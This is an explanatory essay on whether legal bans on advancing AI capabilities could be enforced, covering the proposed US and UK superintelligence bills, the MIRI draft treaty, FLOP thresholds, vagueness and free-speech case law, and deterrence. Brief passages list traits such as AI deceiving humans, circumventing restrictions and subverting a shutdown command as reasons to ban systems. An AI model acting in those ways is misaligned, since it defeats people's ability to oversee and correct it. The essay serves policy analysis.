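# Can a legal ban on advancing AI capabilities be enforced, and how does it compare with technical guarantees?

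## What would a ban on advancing AI capabilities forbid, and who has proposed one?

A ban on advancing AI capabilities is a law or treaty that forbids building AI systems beyond a stated limit, or doing the work that leads to them. As of December 2026 no country has enacted one. Two bills exist, one in the United States Congress and one in the British Parliament, both from September 2026. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, also published a draft international agreement in November 2025. All three texts target superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks, though each words the term differently. Their supporters fear that people would lose control of such a system and have no second chance to get it right.

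### How AI systems become more capable

A current AI model is a collection of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, chips run the model on a piece of data, measure how far the output is from the desired one, adjust the weights to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference comes afterwards, when chips run the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task without changing the weights. The same chips can do both, which makes it harder to permit one and stop the other.

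Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* uses the Nvidia H100 chip as its unit of computing capacity. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years, or ten thousand of them a little over a day.

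Capability research is work that aims to make AI systems able to do more, through more computing power, better algorithms or better data. More computing power is the most visible of these, because it allows a larger model and more rounds of training. Better training algorithms get more capability out of the same number of FLOP, a ratio usually called algorithmic efficiency. Developers can improve data by collecting more of it, cleaning it or generating it with other models.

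A limit on one of the three slows progress without stopping it. If a law capped every training run at 10²⁴ FLOP and researchers doubled algorithmic efficiency each year, then three years later a lawful run would achieve what took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the law passed. The doubling rate is assumed for easy arithmetic, but people who want a cap accept the mechanism. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the MIRI draft), expect models at their proposed ceiling to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time any agreement takes effect.

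In 2026 the debate expanded to include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with little or no human involvement. It mainly speeds up the existing sources of progress. Human researchers can try only so many ideas in a year, and a model that does their work loosens that limit for both algorithms and data.

### What a law can aim at

A legislator can forbid a result, an input or an activity. A ban on the result makes it a crime to build or run superintelligence. It targets what people fear and leaves ordinary AI alone. But if prosecutors have to wait until the forbidden system exists, they will act too late by the sponsors' own account of the danger.

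A ban on an input forbids training runs that use more than a set number of FLOP. Large runs need thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can count, and a company can tell in advance whether a planned run is legal. The weakness, as noted above, is that algorithms and data keep improving under the cap.

The remaining kind of ban is on the activity, and forbids some of the research itself. Restricted research is whatever capability research a given law or agreement forbids. Only this kind of ban applies directly to work on algorithmic efficiency. It is also the hardest to police, since a new training method may start as a few pages of mathematics and a small experiment. It also requires a state to punish people for investigating something, which democracies do rarely and usually with misgivings.

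None of the current proposals relies on a single kind, and they differ mainly in where they put the weight.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some news reports give 3 September as the date of introduction, but the announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the legislation as forthcoming. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent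 American politician to seek an outright ban.

The bill would permanently ban any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also temporarily restrict work on "advanced" systems. According to The Standard, the House text generally defines these as systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the Secretary's new department had its full staff and its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. The ban on modifying and fine-tuning would also stop companies from improving the large models they already have.

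Between its permanent ban and its pause, the bill lists six "precursor" traits and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, points out that the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, say today's models already have that capacity. If they are right, the bill would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories are already building, though the sponsors might not see that as a problem.

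This list of traits is the closest the bill comes to banning research, but it describes systems rather than people's work. As described here, neither the ban on superintelligence nor the pause would forbid a researcher from inventing a more efficient training method and trying it on a small model. The bill's list would apply to the experiment only if the small model displayed one of the traits.

Under the bill, individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Some of the offences require only recklessness, so prosecutors would not always have to prove that the accused meant to break the law. Some violators could instead be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate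 death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. The last duty assumes that officials could find a superintelligence and would still be able to destroy it.

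Some current AI company employees have endorsed the bill, though it would restrain their own work. Among them, Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* names a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who spoke for himself. A law against work inside laboratories depends partly on whether the staff think it legitimate, so these endorsements matter more than those of the usual supporters.

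In September the bill had little chance. Republicans controlled Congress, and President Trump had told the United Nations that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence". The midterm elections then gave Democrats both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But both bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors must introduce them again. The Democrats' 56 senators are four short of the votes needed to end a filibuster and eleven short of those needed to override a veto, and far from all Democrats back a ban.

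Casar has begun to talk about a narrower bill, perhaps because of this arithmetic. In early November he posted the words "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. A day earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had published an assessment of Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In an interview released on 11 November, Reason reports, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, had already planned a bill that included a temporary ban on what Common Dreams' *Citing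 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) calls recursive AI.

A skinny bill would be easier to pass but, in one respect, harder to enforce. The September bill relies partly on a count of computing operations, which a company can calculate and an auditor can check. A ban on recursive self-improvement would cover an activity that is hard to separate from ordinary programming, since programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code. Someone would have to decide how much help from a model makes research a crime.

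### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the House of Commons, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from superintelligence, drafted it. According to ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the bill's purpose is to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence and to establish powers of monitoring and control.

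The British text also uses the word "precursors", but in a different sense from the American bill. In the Sanders–Casar bill, a precursor is a trait of a finished system. In Sobel's bill, as Mondaq (2026) describes it, precursors are resources or inputs that could be used to develop superintelligence, and the state would monitor and restrict them so that they could not contribute materially to it. The British bill would therefore ban superintelligence itself and also control the inputs to it. How far those controls would reach into research depends on what counts as an input. Chips clearly do, and a training algorithm arguably does too.

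Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Bills that start this way seldom get further. Private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Stan (2026) reports in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September in support of the bill.

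The Commons scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, the first real debate on a bill, for 13 November. That debate seems not to have taken place. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a later debate, led by a Welsh member on a general motion on 19 November, as the first that the Commons chamber had ever held on regulating advanced AI.

The government declined to back the bill, calling it "not the right approach". Figueiredo (2026) also reports, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The government gave a fuller argument against a related proposal, an amendment from members of the House of Lords that would let a minister order the emergency shutdown of data centres or AI systems. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office replied that Britain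 cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access at home would not prevent development or misuse elsewhere. The same argument applies with some force to a purely British ban, because most frontier development happens in the United States and China. Sobel and ControlAI would answer that their bill is meant as a first step towards an international prohibition.

By the end of November the government had moved closer to the sponsors' view of the danger, but not to their remedy. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, during Britain's presidency of the group. The four guardrails he proposes in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw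 a line in the sand* cover human oversight, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and keeping AI away from bad actors, but none of them forbids building a more capable system.

### The draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues start from the problem that stops the British government. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore propose an agreement that starts with those two countries, which would then bring in nearly every other country by offering inducements such as access to AI infrastructure and imposing economic sanctions where inducements fail.

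The agreement mainly restricts inputs. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is a tenth of the figure in the American bill. The MIRI researchers cite estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. A new model of that size would be illegal under the agreement but too small to fall under the American pause. The MIRI researchers deliberately chose a low ceiling because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and a ceiling set too high could be fatal.

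The draft agreement that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would make the ceiling enforceable by having governments register chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors know about and can visit. Three standard eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed that limit. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them into these facilities, and monitors would then check what the chips were doing. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of a finished model would keep developers from getting around the ceiling by improving an existing model in large steps.

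The agreement is also the only one of the three proposals that openly restricts research. Scher and colleagues reason that better algorithms would keep improving AI even if everyone obeyed the training limits, so the coalition must also stop research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement impossible to verify. Research on training large models on scattered consumer hardware would presumably be banned for the second reason. In the book's draft, the head of a new international agency could immediately change which research is restricted in an emergency, for thirty days, after which a council of member states would have to approve the change. That is a remarkable power to give an official, but a list of forbidden topics goes out of date as fast as the field moves.

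Punishment works differently here than in the two bills. Each government must stop the forbidden work within its own borders. Countries that don't join would lose access to AI chips, and the book's draft also provides for "protective actions" against violators. A note in the draft compares a single superintelligence in a non-member's hands to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

No government has adopted the text. When Scher and colleagues published it again in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still conceded that the political will did not exist. They wrote that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but that advances in AI could make it less so. Delay weakens the proposal because each improvement in algorithms lets a training run below the ceiling produce a more capable model.

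### Who might break such a law

Whether any of these texts would work depends heavily on who is trying to evade it, and three kinds of violator come up repeatedly.

One kind of actor is the law-abiding company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies have offices, officers, shareholders and very large data centres that inspectors can locate. They are declared organisations, meaning known laboratories or companies that are subject to checks. Such a company would probably not defy a ban openly, but it might well read the ban narrowly, look for research just outside its terms, or continue work that its lawyers thought defensible. The threat of dissolution is aimed at companies like these because they have a great deal to lose.

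An individual researcher with few resources cannot train a frontier model, and the 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft is meant to keep it that way. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and real runs are slower. The same chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, reach 10²² FLOP in roughly a week, and the draft requires no approval below that threshold. A person with this much equipment, or much less, can still look for better algorithms. Any discovery can be shared freely with someone who has enough chips to train a frontier model.

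The last case is a state that runs a covert project, meaning forbidden work whose existence is hidden from inspectors, perhaps after signing the agreement. National criminal law is almost no help here, because the government running the project also employs the prosecutors. Other states have to discover the project and then decide what they are prepared to do about it. The MIRI researchers therefore give as much attention to verification, the methods for gaining justified confidence that another party is keeping the rules, as to the prohibitions themselves. American and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI, but they are a long way from agreeing to inspections.

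The two bills rely mainly on legal deterrence, which discourages an act through the prospect of being caught and punished afterward. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would also develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves to show whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. Such a mechanism is a technical guarantee, meaning a property of hardware, software or cryptography that blocks or exposes an act, provided certain assumptions hold. The two questions to settle are whether the threat of punishment is enough to stop companies, individuals and states from advancing AI capabilities, and whether a technical guarantee can do better.

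## Can the forbidden research be defined precisely enough to prosecute?

To convict someone of restricted research, a prosecutor would have to prove that the accused committed a forbidden act and had the state of mind the law specifies when they did it. If someone trains an illegal model by accident and discovers a month later what it can do, they did not train it knowingly, though they may commit a separate offence by keeping it.

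American criminal law ranks states of mind by how blameworthy they are. People act knowingly when they are aware that their conduct is of the forbidden kind. They act recklessly when they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is, and go ahead anyway. Under strict liability, the prosecution has to prove only the act.

Expert witnesses in a trial over AI research could honestly disagree about whether any forbidden research had taken place, whereas murder trials rarely involve a dispute about whether someone died. The defendant needs only a reasonable doubt, so convictions would depend heavily on how the ban is worded.

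### The wording of the American bill

Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. The definition in their first summary covered any system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human ones across a broad range of tasks. Current models arguably do that already. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced version covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The new test is narrower, but a jury would still have to decide how to divide human thought into domains, and whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert.

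Prosecutors would probably avoid that argument and use the bill's list of precursor traits. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, Reason reports. The first of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A company would count as deploying a system with one of these traits even if it used the system only internally.

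Some of these traits are very broad. A poker program that bluffs well deceives humans, though nobody thinks it could lead to superintelligence. A court would have to decide whether those opening words narrow the list or merely introduce it. "Greatly accelerate" is also open to argument. Reason doubts whether the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic would qualify, but notes that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors say today's models also have another listed trait, the ability to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers. If they are right, the law would apply to anyone with a copy of a comparably capable open-weight model, as well as to the frontier laboratories, because it covers possession.

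Two months before Reason charged that the bill would outlaw today's AI, its sponsors had partly answered the point. Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But in a press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he promised that it would "immediately halt" some capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". That suggests he meant to cover existing systems. A legislature can ban a product that is already in use, as many did with asbestos, so the bill's breadth is a policy choice and doesn't by itself make the text defective.

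The bill's text covers more than Casar describes, which is harder to defend. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which by definition involves little or no human input. The trait in the bill has no such condition, so a model that makes human researchers much faster would qualify even if people made every decision. The term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill, and Reason found no definition of it. Judges start from the text and would give little weight to a sponsor's remarks to reporters.

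The mental element matters more than usual here because developers often don't know what a model can do until they test it. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Harold Staples owned an unregistered rifle that someone had modified to fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under federal law. He said he didn't know it could fire that way. The offence carried up to ten years in prison, and the statute did not mention any state of mind. The Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the features that made the gun illegal. It was unwilling to assume that Congress meant to imprison people for owning an object with a property they didn't know about.

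Some offences in the American bill require only recklessness. To prove it, a prosecutor would have to show that the developers saw a serious risk that their model could automate research and carried on anyway. The best evidence would be the company's own test results and internal messages. This would give companies a reason not to test their models carefully, since the results could be used against them and a careless company could plead ignorance. A legal duty to test would remove most of that incentive.

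The easiest cases to prove would probably be about paperwork. Stan reports that once the pause ended, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and Roll Call adds that it would have to submit plans before development began. A prosecutor who could show that a run exceeded 10²⁵ operations and that the company had no charter would not have to define superintelligence for a jury. The same would be true if a company described one project in its plan and carried out another.

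The bill also punishes attempts, which would let prosecutors act before a forbidden system exists. Attempt normally requires proof of intent. Some companies have provided such evidence publicly. Meta, for example, named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. But a company can easily change a name, and its lawyers would presumably advise it to.

### Defining a ban by its outcome

The British bill instead defines superintelligence by what a system could do to public authorities. A court would have to decide whether the system could do something no system has yet done, but it would not have to compare the system with people across every domain.

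*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (Hernández, 2025) presents a lawyer's objection to definitions like this. It discusses proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. Some campaigners define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernández argues that a law that defines the offence by its outcome cannot apply until that outcome has occurred, and after extinction nobody would be left to enforce it. She recommends that legislators instead prohibit the capabilities and conditions that make the outcome possible.

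Logically, the argument is too strong for the British wording, because "could" refers to a capacity, and courts judge capacities all the time. An explosive is illegal because of what it could do, even if it never goes off. But a chemist can test a sample, whereas there is no accepted test for whether an AI system could overpower a government, and a realistic one would be dangerous. The remaining problem is therefore one of evidence, and it is serious. An earlier American bill, S. 2938, whose text is on congress.wiki, would have set up a testing programme partly to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence at all. Under a criminal ban, a jury would have to decide a version of that question beyond reasonable doubt for one particular system.

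In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, TsviBT asks whether a fuzzy definition is really an obstacle, given that many laws have one. Hernández replies that civilisation can survive the errors of ordinary law. A court that mistakes manslaughter for murder does a terrible wrong, but only to a few people. She also expects companies to treat an AGI ban as multinationals treat tax law, complying with its wording while still achieving perhaps 80 per cent of what it was meant to prevent.

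She proposes combining strict liability with precise thresholds, modelled on nuclear arms control. She cites 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The comparison is loose, because the International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium quantities to plan inspections rather than to set legal limits on possession, and the missile figures come from a voluntary export arrangement. Still, these examples show that governments can organise a control regime around quantities that inspectors can measure.

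Strict liability is harder to justify. Hernández points out that European regulators can fine a company for poor data security whether or not anyone exploits it, and that American export law penalises unlicensed sales regardless of intent. But those penalties are mainly civil, and to imprison someone for breaking the American export rules, prosecutors have to prove that the violation was wilful. Congress could write a strict-liability crime with a twenty-year sentence, but after *Staples* it would have to state very plainly that liability was strict, and judges would dislike it.

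Her tax example also weakens her argument. Precise rules are the easiest for companies to avoid, because companies can see exactly where the limits are. Governments have responded to tax avoidance partly with deliberately vague rules. Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013, for instance, lets the authorities cancel the tax benefit of schemes that cannot reasonably be regarded as reasonable, even when they comply with the letter of the law. That works because the taxpayer loses money rather than going to prison. A criminal ban on AI research needs to be vague enough to cover clever attempts to get around it and clear enough to satisfy a criminal court, and no drafter has yet shown how to do both.

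### One discovery under four definitions

Suppose a university researcher finds a training method that halves the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. She confirms it on a small model using 10²⁰ FLOP, which takes a single H100 a little over a day at full speed. Whether she has committed a crime depends on how the law defines the offence.

She has not violated a ban defined by outcome, because her small model is not superintelligent and could not threaten any public authority. If someone else uses the method to build a superintelligence five years later, a prosecutor would struggle to show that she helped commit the crime. Helping with a crime generally requires an intention to help, and publishing a paper that thousands of people read is weak evidence of that intention.

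She wouldn't break a FLOP limit either. Her experiment used a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁵ operations in the American bill and a hundredth of the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft. But her discovery lets everyone else legally train models that the American pause used to cover. A model that needed 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP now needs 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The proposed Secretary of Artificial Intelligence could halve the threshold at the next annual adjustment, but only after hearing about the method, which may take a long time if the researcher works for a company that keeps it secret.

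A FLOP limit is still the easiest definition to use in court, because an expert can check the size of a run afterwards from the logs. Accountants and lawyers would have to settle details such as whether the total includes failed runs or the computing used to generate training data, but they settle details of this kind routinely.

The third possibility is to forbid systems with certain measured capabilities. Hernández suggests, as illustrations, the ability to replicate autonomously, to acquire resources at scale or to deceive systematically. The researcher's small model would be legal under any such test. A larger model trained with her method might not be, and its developer would then be liable. But a model's measured capabilities depend on the tools it can use, the instructions it receives and how hard the testers try. A legal model might become illegal because somebody had written better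 software to run it with, and everyone who possessed a copy would become an offender without having changed it. A statute could name a fixed test instead. Developers would then know what the law required, but they would also know which test a model had to appear incapable on.

The American precursor list could apply to the researcher by accident. If she used an AI assistant that greatly sped up her work, she possessed a system with the first trait on the list. Possessing that assistant would be a crime, even though her discovery would be legal.

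Only a ban on the activity itself, as in the MIRI draft, covers what she did. Suppose it forbids work intended to reduce the computing needed to train large models. She intended that, and she probably said so in her notes and grant application. But a mathematician who works on weather forecasting might find the same method while trying to solve large systems of equations faster. His formula would be identical to hers, but he would have no forbidden purpose. The case against her therefore depends entirely on her intent, and someone who wanted to evade the law could describe the work as weather forecasting from the start.

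Allowing research on inference would make the forbidden research harder to define, because many improvements help both training and inference. FlashAttention, a widely used method published in 2022, speeds up both by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory. Exempting inference research would therefore exempt much of training research too, while banning both would stop companies from making today's models cheaper to run, which few supporters of a ban say they want.

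A precise law can also cover the wrong thing. The American ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, listed particular models and features. Manufacturers removed some of the listed features and sold very similar rifles legally. The law was clear about what it covered, but the features it listed were only loosely related to how dangerous a gun was. Developers might well get around a list of banned training techniques in the same way, and sooner, because algorithms are easier to redesign than rifles.

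### Would an American court find the ban too vague?

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can enforce it as they please. A FLOP limit would pass easily, but a ban on research that "could lead to" superintelligence would be much more open to a vagueness challenge.

The closest cautionary precedent is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that lengthened prison terms for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The justices concluded that judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk or to decide how much of it was enough. Both complaints apply to a clause about what might lead to superintelligence, since leading researchers disagree by decades about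 when it might arrive. However, the sentencing law required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime. The Court said it did not generally object to laws that apply a risk standard to what a defendant actually did, and a prosecutor under the AI bill would at least have a real model to point to.

Drug law is a better precedent for the government. Chemists can alter a banned drug slightly and sell the result as a new substance, much as a researcher could work just outside a list of forbidden methods. Congress therefore banned any substance "substantially similar" to certain controlled drugs in its structure and effects. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required proof that the seller knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it so. The Court added that this requirement reduces concerns about vagueness, because people who know what they are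 dealing with can hardly claim surprise. The American bill requires only recklessness, which makes it more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. Requiring knowledge instead would reduce that risk but lead to fewer convictions.

Courts also usually refuse to let people whose conduct a law plainly covers challenge the whole law by arguing that it is unclear for someone else. A laboratory that ran thousands of AI agents to design its next model would have trouble claiming it never suspected that this might count as automating research, while a professor with a coding assistant would have a much better case. If judges didn't strike the clause down altogether, they would probably read it narrowly and apply it only to flagrant cases.

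### Research as speech

The First Amendment protects speech, which includes much of research, such as papers, lectures and discussions at a whiteboard. It gives far less protection to conduct. Running ten thousand chips for a month is conduct, even if the purpose is to learn something, just as explosives laws apply to chemists doing research. The difficulty is in classifying work that falls between discussing ideas and running computations on that scale.

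American law already contains something close to a ban on an area of knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, restricts all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government releases it, no matter who produced it. A physicist who works out a weapon design alone, with no access to official secrets, has produced restricted data, so lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act punishes people for passing the data on with intent to harm the United States or help another country, or with reason to believe it will do either, but not for having had the idea.

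Courts have barely tested this rule. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the journalist Howard Morland, had pieced the explanation together from unclassified documents and interviews. An order that blocks publication in advance is a prior restraint, which American judges treat as the most suspect limit on speech. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, granted one anyway because he thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. About six months later, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its case before an appeals court could rule.

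People who want AI methods kept secret can therefore cite only one trial judge's temporary order, which concerned the design of a particular weapon whose effects everyone understood. A training method that halves computing costs is several steps further from any catastrophe, because somebody would still have to build the dangerous system. The government would also be imposing secrecy much later. Nuclear weapons research began inside a secret wartime programme, while most of the ideas behind current AI appeared in open papers, and researchers worldwide know them.

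The next important cases came from export controls on encryption, which treated some software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, the instructions that programmers write and read. Officials told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The judges held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. They also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt access to a court. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never produced a judgment.

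*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it also held that the government may regulate what code makes a computer do, if it has a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens speech no more than necessary. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met this test.

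For the researcher with the new training method, these cases suggest that Congress could limit large training runs. The government would argue that it was regulating what the chips produce, and courts usually defer to it when it gives plausible evidence of a danger to national security. But a rule against publishing her paper would restrict speech because of its content, so the government would have to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means available. If she needed official permission before publishing, judges would ask the questions that the Ninth Circuit asked in *Bernstein*. Her small experiment is the hardest part to classify because the Supreme Court has never directly decided whether the First Amendment protects scientific experiments as such.

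Supporters of a research ban face a difficulty because the Constitution most strongly protects the sharing of a method, the step that would let every other developer use it. Banning large training runs would be comparatively safe in court, but a FLOP limit already does that.

The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist organisations, even advice on settling disputes peacefully. So Congress can sometimes punish people for teaching what they know. But the Court stressed that the law applied only to help given to, or in coordination with, particular foreign groups, and that it left people free to speak and write independently. A ban on sharing efficient training methods with anyone would go well beyond that.

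A treaty wouldn't get around these limits. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court refused to let an international agreement override constitutional rights. The book version of the MIRI draft includes an emergency power over restricted research, which seems particularly vulnerable to a constitutional challenge if the United States were to use it against publications. Congress could probably reduce the risk by limiting the list to experiments and training runs and giving researchers a quick appeal to a judge.

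Legal argument about AI and free speech has so far mostly concerned what models produce. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the death of a boy who had become attached to a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. If higher courts agree, companies would lose one argument against restrictions on their models. This would make little difference to researchers, because a paper is the researcher's own speech whatever the legal status of a chatbot's output.

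### Scientific freedom in Europe

European law protects research more explicitly but also lets governments limit it more readily. Under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Article 52 lets a legislature restrict that freedom by law if the restriction leaves the essence of the right intact and goes no further than is necessary for a legitimate aim. A court would therefore ask whether a milder measure would be enough, such as licensing large training runs instead of forbidding the study of training methods.

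The EU hasn't yet tested how far it can restrict AI research. Its AI Act prohibits putting AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them for certain practices, such as social scoring. As Hernández points out, a company can still build a prohibited system internally, and the usual penalty is a fine. She expected an AGI ban to follow the same pattern. At least some American legislators are willing to go further, since their bill includes prison terms. The AI Act also exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, so a European ban on research would reverse a deliberate choice.

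Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has one of the strongest guarantees of scientific freedom. It declares research free and gives legislators no general power to limit it, so any restriction must protect another constitutional value, such as human life. German law still makes some research on human embryos a crime. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetic engineering against a challenge based partly on scientific freedom. It reasoned that legislators have a special duty of care when science can't yet settle a technology's long-term consequences. The ruling is a very useful precedent for supporters of a ban on AI research, though the rules mostly regulated how people used modified organisms and didn't forbid studying them.

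British judges have less power over an act of Parliament. If Sobel's bill became law, a researcher could argue that it violated the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects academic expression under Article 10 and requires criminal offences to be reasonably clear under Article 7. Judges would first try to interpret the act to respect those rights. If they couldn't, the higher courts could declare it incompatible with the Convention, but the act would remain in force until Parliament or ministers changed it.

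## Can the threat of punishment deter AI researchers and companies?

Once a legislature has defined the offence, it still has to deter people from committing it. Economists usually analyse deterrence with a model from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from breaking it than from spending their time and money on anything else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different things.

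### A researcher and a company

Becker wrote an offender's expected utility, roughly how good the prospect looks to that person, as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, and f is the punishment expressed as a sum of money. The function U converts money into the value a person places on it. Y includes satisfaction as well as cash, which matters for scientists, although a secret project can't offer them public credit for a discovery. For someone who values every dollar equally, the expression reduces to Y − pf. The threat then deters that person when pf exceeds the gain, which is Y minus the pay for lawful work.

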